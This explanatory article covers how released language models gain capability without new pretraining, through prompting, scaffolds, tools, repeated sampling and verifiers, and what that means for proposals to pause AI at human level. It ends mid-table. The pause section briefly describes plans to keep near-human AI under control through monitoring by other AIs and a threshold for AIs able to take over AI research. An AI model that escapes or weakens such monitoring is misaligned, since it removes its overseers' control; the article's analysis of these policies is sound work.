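# How Much a Released AI Model Can Improve Without New Pretraining

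## What stays fixed and what can change after a model is released

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers, determine how it turns input into output. Training sets the weights at great expense, most of which the developer has already paid by the time it releases the model. Results can still improve after release as users find better ways to phrase requests, programmers connect the model to other software, customers pay for it to work longer on each task, and developers add some cheap further training. Researchers disagree sharply about how much these changes improve results. The answer matters to anyone who wants to keep AI below some level of ability, because a rule about training large new models does not cover these improvements.

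### From a bare model to an agent

Developers set the weights in stages. The first and usually most expensive is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. For text, it learns to predict the next token, a chunk about the length of a short word. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

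Suppose a shop's invoicing program has dated an invoice 29 February 2100, which doesn't exist because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The shop asks a model to fix the bug. A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it receives, and a complaint on a programmers' forum is likely to be followed by another complaint. After post-training, the model answers the same request with the leap-year rule and a corrected function. The function is a guess because the model doesn't have the shop's code.

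A prompt is the text that a model receives. The shop's programmer can improve the prompt by pasting in the faulty function and asking for the leap-year rules before any code. The programmer can then add tools, which are other programs that the model can call. A model outputs only tokens, so it uses a tool by outputting a request in an agreed format. Ordinary software around the model detects the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt. This software is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. It supplies prompts, tools, memory and control flow (the rules for what happens next).

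If the scaffold can now open and edit the shop's files, run the shop's tests, and keep calling the model until the tests pass or an allowance of tokens (the inference budget) runs out, the model and scaffold together form an agent. The agent might find that the program contains two copies of the date function, fix one, see a test fail, and fix the other. The tests serve as a verifier, which is any test, program or model that judges whether a candidate answer is right. The model's weights are the same as they were in the example of the pasted function.

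*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) sorts such improvements into five types: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating better data for fine-tuning. It compares them by compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The paper calls them all "post-training enhancements", which can mislead because only some of them change the model's weights. Fine-tuning on better data changes the weights, and so does training a model to use a web browser, but a new prompt or scaffold does not.

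### Three things called "the same model"

In the strictest sense, two systems use the same model if their weights are identical. The systems can differ in their prompts, tools, scaffolds, inference budgets and methods of picking an answer, but the model can't be trained further. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can check that they match by comparing files.

People also call two versions "the same model" when they share their pretraining but differ in post-training, which allows much more change. In this sense, the model that answered the shop's complaint with another complaint is the same as the one that answered with a corrected function. The term "capped model", meaning a model that is allowed no new pretraining, is therefore ambiguous unless we also say whether post-training may continue.

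A company can keep a product name while changing the weights, standing instructions, default token allowance or tools behind it, and users may not notice. It can even put a newly pretrained model under the same name. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, openly used the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for two sets of weights, released in June and October 2024. A rise in scores under one product name could come from any of these changes, so on its own it is weak evidence of what fixed weights can do.

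Published research often doesn't make clear which sense applies. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Of the papers whose full text they could examine, only 18.4% gave the date of the evaluation, and without that date a product name does not identify particular weights. Among full texts about reasoning models, which can write out long working before they answer, 21.2% reported whether the reasoning was on or off.

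Even careful comparisons of test conditions can also change the model. To illustrate how the effects of weaker test conditions compound, Gringras and Salahshoor chained together published scores and calculated the fraction of performance that remains after each step down. For the step to a weaker scaffold, that fraction is 0.53. But as they point out, this step also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 0.53 combines the effects of changing the scaffold and changing the model.

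### Measured capability and real capability

Elicitation means finding the conditions under which a model performs best on a task. Any one score comes from one set of conditions, and better conditions might have produced a higher score. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the best the model could reach. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a capability claim that omits the elicitation is only "a claim about a testing configuration".

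The gap between low and high elicitation can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores of 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. That comparison isolates the effect of elicitation only if both scores came from the same weights, which the model's name alone does not guarantee. Elicitation also affects the time horizons that the evaluation group METR reports. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, and METR treats its figures as lower bounds. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, METR's researchers spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and put less effort into the others. Some of the difference between models in such a series may therefore come from tuning.

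"The best the model could reach" needs limits, because almost any model could reach a perfect score with unlimited spending or a scaffold that already contains the answers. A higher score on the same weights can mean at least four different things, and a single upgrade may combine more than one of them.

A higher score after release may mean that someone removed a handicap. If the shop's first scaffold hid the file with the second copy of the date function, no model could have fixed the bug. Giving the model access to that file raises the score, but it improves only the measurement. Adding a component to a scaffold can also handicap the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment that isolated the parts of one scaffold. Tools added 3.3 percentage points, middleware (software that sits between the model and its tools) added 2.2, and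 long-term memory added 5.6, but the system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of each task) lowered the score by 2.3. A test with only that prompt added would have underestimated the model.

The combined system can also become more capable while the model itself does not. If the agent has a calendar library, for example, the model no longer needs the leap-year rule. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model studied a type of task and wrote a scaffold, which a weaker and cheaper model then ran. The tasks required tracking who believes what about whom, including under deception. The best scaffolds fixed about 83% of the errors that the weaker model made alone, and some of them handed the work to a deterministic solver, ordinary code that computes the answer by fixed rules. The paper concludes that scaffolding "reallocates" reasoning capability and does not replace it. That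 seems right, and it means that the gain depends on having a stronger model to write the scaffold, although the weaker model can then run it without the stronger one.

The help can also come as hints. *STaD* (2026) tested models on mathematics and reasoning problems with missing intermediate steps filled in, and counted a problem as solved if any of the assisted versions led to the right answer. Scores rose on all three benchmarks, most on the two harder ones. The paper states that this is not improved capability. The gains are useful for finding where the model's own reasoning broke off, but the missing steps came from outside the model.

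Sometimes the extra points come from spending more to run the model. If the shop runs the agent twenty times, it raises the chance that at least one attempt is correct, which researchers call pass@k for k attempts. The shop benefits only if its tests can identify a correct attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) used one simple scaffold and gave models larger token budgets, summaries of earlier work when the prompt grew too long, and repeated chances to submit. It describes its results as a conservative lower bound because better ways of using the same tokens might raise scores further. In the 2023 survey paper that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* summarizes, most techniques left the cost of running the model unchanged, while a few raised it by up to about 100 times.

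The least valuable gain comes from fitting the method to the test. A programmer who has seen the shop's tests could add "2100 is not a leap year" to the prompt, and the agent would pass without getting better at fixing the next bug. Training can accidentally have a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* warns that newer models may have trained on material that overlaps with the public problems of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. The usual safeguard is to test on held-out tasks, which nobody used while developing the technique. Testing the technique on other models is a weaker check. *Harness Engineering* notes that the scaffold that gained 5.6 points from memory also helped models from four different families, which suggests that its developers had not fitted it to one model, though they could still have fitted it to one kind of task.

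### Why proposals to hold AI near human level depend on this

Some people want to let AI reach roughly human level, then pause to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, says they usually argue that AI is not catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level AI will help with safety research. Dickens counts an AI as human-level if it does most jobs at least as well as skilled humans.

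The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has worked out a detailed plan called AI 2040: Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026. The group's *AI 2040 Plan A* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would verify each other's data centres, make AI research public and raise the permitted level of capability together. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, co-author Daniel Kokotajlo says that in the mid-2030s AI would become "exactly as good as a top human expert at basically every profession", and the countries would make "a complete halt at that level". He thinks people could still control such systems, because other AIs can monitor them and human experts can judge their work. Vast numbers of them would then research alignment, and if they failed, the halt could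 continue. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan does not begin with a full stop because the group expects one to collapse within a decade or so. The group puts the chance that governments adopt anything like the plan at 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do.

Dickens would rather pause as soon as possible. One of his objections is that an AI able to speed up safety research can also speed up capability research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. This applies directly to fixed models, since writing better scaffolds is capability research whose progress is easy to measure.

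Plan A would begin with a worldwide pause on new training runs, probably enforced by checks that data centres only run existing models. Under such checks, developers could still improve prompts, tools and scaffolds and increase inference budgets. The plan would later add a moving ceiling on capabilities, which Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Inspectors would judge a model by what it can do with the elicitation methods of that day, but those methods could improve during the halt, which would last for years. Kokotajlo himself told 80,000 Hours that "we haven't begun to explore all the different scaffolding and software" that existing models could support. He was predicting economic change on the scale of the internet rather than estimating danger, but that software could also make a halted model more capable.

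The campaign group PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* proposes a pause on large general models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). It concedes that this threshold may not be safe, partly because changes in "runtime usage" can greatly improve performance.

One remedy is the "safety buffer" that Epoch AI recommends, under which developers restrict a capability if they project that later enhancements will make it dangerous. The techniques in Epoch's survey always had a one-time cost below 10% of the cost of pretraining, and often below 0.1%, which means many more people can develop them than can train a frontier model. A draft roadmap for a cautious AI company, published as a supplement to AI 2040, takes another approach and includes further elicitation in the threshold itself. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*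 explains that the company should by default pause once its AIs could take over AI research and safety work after further elicitation, whether or not they are "well elicited" yet. Both remedies require someone to estimate, before better scaffolds exist, how much they could raise a model's score. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, the low and high figures were almost 30 points apart.

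## Why the same weights can produce better results

Given a prompt, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running it draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The weights therefore determine only how likely each answer is for a given prompt, so results can improve a lot without new weights. A better prompt can make correct answers more likely. If correct answers are still rare, people can draw many answers and keep a good one, or use other software for the hardest part of the work.

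### Examples and written reasoning

Suppose the shop asks a model to write out dates in words, and the first is 03/04/2026. A British reader would take this as 3 April and an American as 4 March. Pretraining text contains both conventions, so the model may produce either. If the prompt starts with a few solved cases, such as 14/03/2026 followed by "14 March 2026", the model becomes more likely to write "3 April 2026". Researchers call this few-shot prompting. The examples select one of the things the model could already do. This may be part of why, as Davidson and colleagues observe, enhancements often start to work only once a model is large enough.

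Because models tend to continue patterns, mistakes in earlier turns can make later answers worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They also edited the record of earlier turns to make a chosen share of the totals wrong. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even models with more than 200 billion weights. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this "self-conditioning" has the same cause as the effect of few-shot prompting, since a likely continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors.

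Asking a model to write out its reasoning lets it work through longer chains of calculation. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can do many calculations in parallel, but one that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can do per token. Once the model writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next token, and all the layers are available for the steps that follow.

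Li, Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a circuit of T logic gates can if it writes out T steps. Without those steps, it can solve only a much narrower class of problems. They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring, where each step needs the previous result. Networks that answered directly needed great depth or failed, while shallow networks succeeded if they wrote out the steps. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the input length adds little computational power, but one that grows in proportion to the length adds substantially more on sequential problems. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly the difference between ten steps and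 a thousand.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that any particular trained model has them. When Sinha and colleagues asked models for the total of many words in a single turn, even the largest models that answered directly could not reliably add more than six numbers. Prompting for written steps raised that limit considerably. GPT-5, which its developer trained to reason at length, managed 2,176, but it is also a different model.

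### Many attempts at one problem

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try (p = 0.02), its chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries (k = 100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

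For a single problem, independence is a fair assumption, because each attempt is a fresh random draw from the same probabilities. But the formula gives the wrong answer when applied to a benchmark's average success rate. Suppose a model solves half the problems 4% of the time and the other half never. The average is still 2%, but 100 attempts solve only about 49% of the problems. Difficulty varies in real benchmarks too. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. Using each problem's measured success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

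*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test of repeated sampling, with up to 10,000 answers per problem from models that are now far behind. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250. The best system of the time solved 43% with one attempt. The 56% counts a bug as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. A programmer fixing a new bug doesn't have those tests to identify a correct attempt and should expect a lower success rate.

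Pythia-160M, a tiny model, had a gain that looks even larger, from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. The grading covered only final answers, and many MATH answers are short numbers, so lucky guesses probably account for some of that rise. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to easier problems and found over 90% of it sound, but those answers came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much stronger model.

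The overall curves in that study rose slowly and smoothly over several orders of magnitude, even though the formula predicts a failure rate that shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The failure rate on each mathematics problem did shrink exponentially, but a small fraction of problems had extremely low success rates, and these accounted for most of the remaining failures as the number of attempts grew. The average therefore follows a power law (the remaining gap shrinks like k^−b for some constant b), and b depends only on how densely problems cluster near p = 0. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same link between the hardest problems and the power law.

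By the same formula, after k attempts, the next one adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success. For p = 0.02, the first attempt adds 2 percentage points and the 101st adds about 0.27. Another attempt adds little on problems the model has almost certainly solved already or has almost no chance of solving, so a fixed number of attempts does the most good on the problems in between. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested this by using a related model's past results on the same problems to guess which were solvable, then allocating attempts accordingly. On the hardest set, the share solved rose from 14% to 27% with the same total number of attempts. The gain depended on recognising success accurately, and it almost disappeared when the checker accepted even 5% of wrong answers.

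### Picking the right attempt

Someone who draws 100 answers still has to choose one to submit. In the earlier problem with p = 0.02, 1,000 attempts would produce about 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would accept 19 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 19 of the 68 accepted answers, about 28%, would be right. If the verifier accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, it would accept about one of them, and about 95% of the accepted answers would be right.

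Iyengar gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that a single attempt is right, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Each attempt is both right and accepted with probability a = tp, and accepted, whether right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer, its chance of being right after N attempts is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). As N grows, this chance approaches but never exceeds a/s.

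| Verifier, with p = 0.02 | Right after 100 attempts | Right after unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 87% | 100% |
| Accepts 95% of right and 0.1% of wrong answers | 82% | 95% |
| Accepts 95% of right and 5% of wrong answers | 28% | 28% |
| None (random choice) | 2% | 2% |

The verifier with a 5% false acceptance rate works well on a problem that the model solves half the time, where 95% of the answers it accepts are right. It fails at p = 0.02 because wrong answers outnumber right ones by 49 to 1. For most accepted answers to be right, the false acceptance rate f must be smaller than tp/(1 − p), which here is about 1.9%. Repeated sampling is most tempting when right answers are rare, which is also when the verifier has to be most accurate.

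Where no test exists, a common substitute is majority voting, which submits the most frequent answer. It works if the right answer is more likely than any other single answer, even if its probability is well under 50%. A model that gives the right answer 40% of the time will succeed if its mistakes are scattered over many different answers, but if one mistake comes up 45% of the time, more votes make the wrong result more certain. In Brown and colleagues' data for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Voting and reward models (models trained to score answers) often failed to select those right answers, and the largest improvement from any of these methods over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

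Asking several AI judges about each answer helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, another set drawn from MATH, and found that a third had been accepted by at least six of eight judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the final results hardly changed. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine judgements cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and added 4.8 points with 64 attempts. Ordinary software can provide a more independent check. *T1* (2025) uses a tool to filter out wrong answers before the final choice, and proves for a simple two-answer case that better filtering improves the result.

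A verifier can also make results worse. Iyengar found that when a system had only one attempt per bug on SWE-bench Verified, submitting only the fixes an AI verifier approved lowered the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. The verifier rejected some correct fixes, and the system could not try again.

### Tools and memory outside the model

A tool lets a model hand a task it does unreliably to a reliable program. Suppose a model multiplies long numbers correctly 60% of the time. If it calls a calculator 90% of the time and copies the result correctly, its accuracy rises to 96%, and the remaining errors come from not making the call. Davidson and colleagues describe an early example, Toolformer, which had 6.7 billion weights and was fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on benchmarks of arithmetic, facts and dates.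 Toolformer needed that fine-tuning, but current models are already trained to use tools, and a scaffold can offer them a new one through the prompt alone.

Tools can also bring in information that the weights lack. A search engine can return yesterday's exchange rate, and a test run can show which line of the invoicing program crashed. The model could not reliably work out either by reasoning for longer.

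External memory lets an agent use information that doesn't fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. An agent working for hours produces far more text than that, so the scaffold can save notes, plans and partial results in files and put the relevant ones into a later prompt. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists the file system as persistent memory among the standard patterns for building scaffolds. Another method, memory retrieval, searches stored text for passages similar to the one the model is working on.

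Larger context windows haven't made this unnecessary. In *Fragments*, Fowler (2026) reports from a retreat for software developers that a bigger window doesn't ensure that a model focuses on the right parts, and that one participant keeps the agent's instruction file under 200 lines. Sinha and colleagues' experiment supports this concern, at least for smaller models. Even when they corrected every total in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length alone reduced accuracy. Deleting the old turns reduced self-conditioning. A good memory system therefore helps partly by leaving things out. It can also preserve a mistake. If the agent writes "the date function is fixed" in its notes when it isn't, every later call starts from that claim.

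### Splitting a task and checking each step

A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of finishing correctly, if errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the result.

Now suppose that a check after each step catches 80% of errors, never rejects a correct step, and allows one retry, which again succeeds 95% of the time. The probability of getting a step right rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988, and the chance of completing a 20-step task rises to about 79%. The longest task the model completes at least half the time grows from 13 steps to 57, even though each attempt at a step is still only 95% likely to succeed. Modest improvements in a scaffold could therefore produce large jumps in a model's time horizon.

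Checking each step can also make an impractical search feasible. Suppose a solution requires 20 choices in a row, and the model makes each one correctly 10% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 10^20 tries. With a perfect check after every choice, the model needs about ten tries per choice on average, or 200 in all. This only works if someone knows how to judge a half-finished solution.

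In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting to an extreme by making a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for each move in the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call included only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The scaffold sampled answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the new position to the next call. The model's error rate was around one in a thousand, so a single pass without voting would have contained about a thousand errors, while the full system made none.

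Their formula shows why a small lead is enough. If the model gets a step right with probability p, and all its errors give the same wrong answer, then sampling until one answer leads by k votes gives a per-step success rate of 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). On the 20-step task, a lead of two votes gives a success rate of about 95% for the whole task and takes an average of roughly 2.2 calls per step. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

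The result is evidence that a system can be far more reliable than the model inside it, but it is much weaker evidence that this holds for ordinary work. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and the division into steps, each move had exactly one right answer, and, as they acknowledge, a short program can solve the whole puzzle. In ordinary work, finding the steps is often the hard part. A bug fix also has many acceptable versions, so votes for it won't match exactly.

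All these calculations assume that errors are independent, but they may not be. Some tasks may be harder than others, which can raise the overall success rate for the same per-step average. If the model gets every step right on half its tasks and 90% of steps right on the rest, it still averages 95% per step, but its overall success rate without checks is 56%, not 36%. Retries can also repeat the original mistake, which lowers the success rate. If retries in the 20-step example succeed only half the time, the rate falls from 79% to 54%, and if they always fail, it returns to 36%.

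Errors can also spread from one step to the next, as Sinha and colleagues showed with altered records. But in their tests, the accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the independence assumption is probably safer for models of that kind. Meyerson and colleagues instead discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, because they thought both were signs of a confused start. When the software tried to repair badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independent errors would predict. Discarding such answers made this happen less often, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

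### Where sampling and checking stop working

Repeated sampling can in principle produce any answer to which a model gives some probability, but it is impractical when that probability is near zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, reaching a 50% chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is 35 for p = 0.02 and about 690,000 for p = 0.000001. None of the Pythia models solved a single CodeContests programming problem in 10,000 attempts each. Adding a second model often helps less than expected, because models tend to fail on the same problems. Of 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had fixed. Better prompts, smaller steps or further training may raise p, although researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones reliable.

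If the verifier is unreliable, the ceiling a/s holds at any budget. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used a programming benchmark's ordinary tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to decide which programs were correct. For many weaker models, even the programs that passed the ordinary tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could close the gap.

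In a test of four models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model, even with free computation, if an accepted wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one did good. The model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the ordinary tests more often. The tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the previous finding because the two use different denominators. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass, but it makes so few that most of its passing programs are right. For anyone improving a capped model, a test suite that was good enough for an older model may therefore not be good enough for a newer one.

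Even a perfect verifier doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Suppose the invoicing program needs a random ten-digit licence code that appears nowhere in the model's training data. The program can check a code instantly, but each guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. If the code is in a file that the agent can open, the agent can simply look it up. Whether such a limit is permanent therefore depends on what the agent can access with its tools, and sometimes on whether an experiment could reveal the missing fact.

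Finally, retries can't correct errors that no check notices. In the 20-step example, the check misses 20% of errors. Allowing unlimited retries instead of one raises the overall success rate only from 79% to 81%, because almost all the remaining failures come from steps that wrongly passed the check. Asking the model to check itself is a partial remedy at best. Sinha and colleagues found that self-verification prompts did not fully eliminate self-conditioning. Further improvement requires a check that can catch different mistakes. If the model treats 2100 as a leap year and the shop's tests never try that date, the tests will pass no matter how many times the agent runs them.

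## Estimates of the gain in units of training compute

Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing techniques because a point is easier to gain on some tests than on others. Davidson and colleagues' 2023 review was the first systematic attempt to measure the gains from all five classes of technique in one unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

### From percentage points to compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a technique takes four steps to calculate:

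1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The definition assumes that developers spend the compute as efficiently as possible in every case.

Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP scores 50% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, and a new scaffold raises this to 56%. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that scores on this benchmark rise by about 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute. Gaining six points through training would therefore take 10^(6/12), or about 3.2, times as much compute. On MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH, scores rise by about 17 points per tenfold increase,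 so the same gain would take only 2.3 times as much. If a tenfold increase added only two points on some other benchmark, a six-point gain there would take 1,000 times as much. A large compute-equivalent gain can therefore come from a powerful technique or from a benchmark on which extra training barely helps.

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running experiments, for cases where a smaller model with the technique beat a larger model without it. They then divided the larger model's training compute by the smaller model's. Most of their figures are lower bounds, because if the smaller model beats one with 20 times its compute, the gain is more than 20 but could be 21 or 200. For each benchmark they generally kept the highest ratio they found. This gives the tightest bound if the gain is the same at every model size, but if the gain varies, it favors the sizes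 where the technique helps most. In both cases the bound applies only to that benchmark, so "above 20" doesn't mean above 20 on a typical task.

### What the 2023 review found

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. The table gives two or more examples from each class except scaffolding, where most papers lacked the data for an estimate.

| Class | Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running (multiple) |
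|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1 |
| Tools | Memory retrieval | Above 43 on one text-prediction dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| Prompting | Few-shot prompting | Above 26 on one set of language tasks, lower on others | 0 | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting | Chain of thought (written reasoning) | Above 9 on several benchmarks | 0 | 10 |
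| Scaffolding | LATS agent | Above 10 on programming | 0 | 80 |
| Solution choice | Verifier picks from 100 answers | Above 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Solution choice | AlphaCode's selection methods | About 6 on programming | 0.45% | Under 2 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, above 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1 |
| Data | Learning from a larger model's answers | About 10 | 2.5% | 1 |
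| Data | InstructGPT | Above 3,900 on following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Toolformer's figure is the ratio of GPT-3's training compute, roughly 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, to Toolformer's, 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. On question answering, Toolformer beat a model with only 7 times its compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement, even though it had a translation tool. The gain for a single enhanced model can therefore range from 1 to more than 20, depending on the task. The comparison with GPT-3 is also rough, because the two models come from different families and differ in more than compute.

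The chain-of-thought figure comes from comparing models within one family, Google's PaLM. On two sets of mathematical word problems, asking for written reasoning helped the version with 62 billion weights more than increasing its size to 540 billion weights did. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the ratio of compute is 540/62, or about 9. But the largest PaLM had seen too little text for its size, so the comparison understated the benefit of extra compute and overstated that of the prompt. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models that were probably better trained, on tasks that mostly involved less mathematics. On seven of eight benchmarks, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave no meaningful answer.

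LATS is an agent that searches through a tree of possible solutions, testing its code and reflecting on failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with basic prompting. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the training compute of either model, but common estimates put GPT-4's at ten times GPT-3.5's. The agent considers five candidates at each of up to eight levels and calls the model twice per candidate, so it can use up to 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 times the usual compute for running the model.

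Both LATS figures are less certain than they appear. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, 2024) puts the running cost at about 168 times the baseline, which the agent's developers confirmed as about right. It also collects four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4 without a scaffold, ranging from 67% to 87%. GPT-3.5 with LATS scored 86.9%, which does not exceed the highest of these, so a comparison with that score does not support the lower bound of 10.

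InstructGPT has the largest figure in the table. OpenAI made it by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations of following instructions, then using reinforcement learning to produce answers that people would prefer. Judged by human preferences, the fine-tuning was worth more than 30 times the training compute and the reinforcement learning more than another 130 times, which multiply to 3,900. No one has trained a GPT-3 with 3,900 times the compute to compare. The largest GPT-3 in the comparison was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so multiplying the two gains assumes that a gain measured at one size also holds at another. The reinforcement learning also optimised for human preference, the same measure used to estimate these gains. The gain was above 130 times on a test of truthfulness and two of summarising, but there was little or no improvement on many other language benchmarks.

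The one-time compute is small because fine-tuning used very little text. OpenAI pretrained the GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens. The verifier in the table was trained on 7,500 problems with 100 solutions each, at about 200 tokens per solution, which makes 150 million tokens, or 0.05% of the pretraining text. The 10% in the table is for Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers. None of these figures includes human work, which can cost more than the compute. For another verifier, people labelled 800,000 reasoning steps, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

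### Gains at other scales and in combination

Researchers choose which benchmarks to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it favours their technique. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge both biases and have little confidence in any single estimate, but they think the estimates are informative in aggregate. That seems right for the models of 2020 to 2023. Applying the figures to a current model requires knowing how a gain changes with scale and whether it remains when the model already uses other techniques, and the review had almost no data on either.

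*Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on five models of increasing size. After pretraining, each model could search the pretraining datasets while answering questions. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, this retrieval helped the smallest model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5.3. The multiplier rose to 7.2 for the next size up, then fell steadily to 2.9 for the largest. Even the largest model used only about a twenty-seventh of the compute that Davidson and colleagues assume for GPT-4, so these results could considerably overstate what retrieval would do for a frontier model today.

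Fang and colleagues also combined techniques on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, keeping its weights fixed. They converted its scores into compute using the curve from their own five models, so the multipliers are approximate.

| Added to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MMLU score | Compute-equivalent gain |
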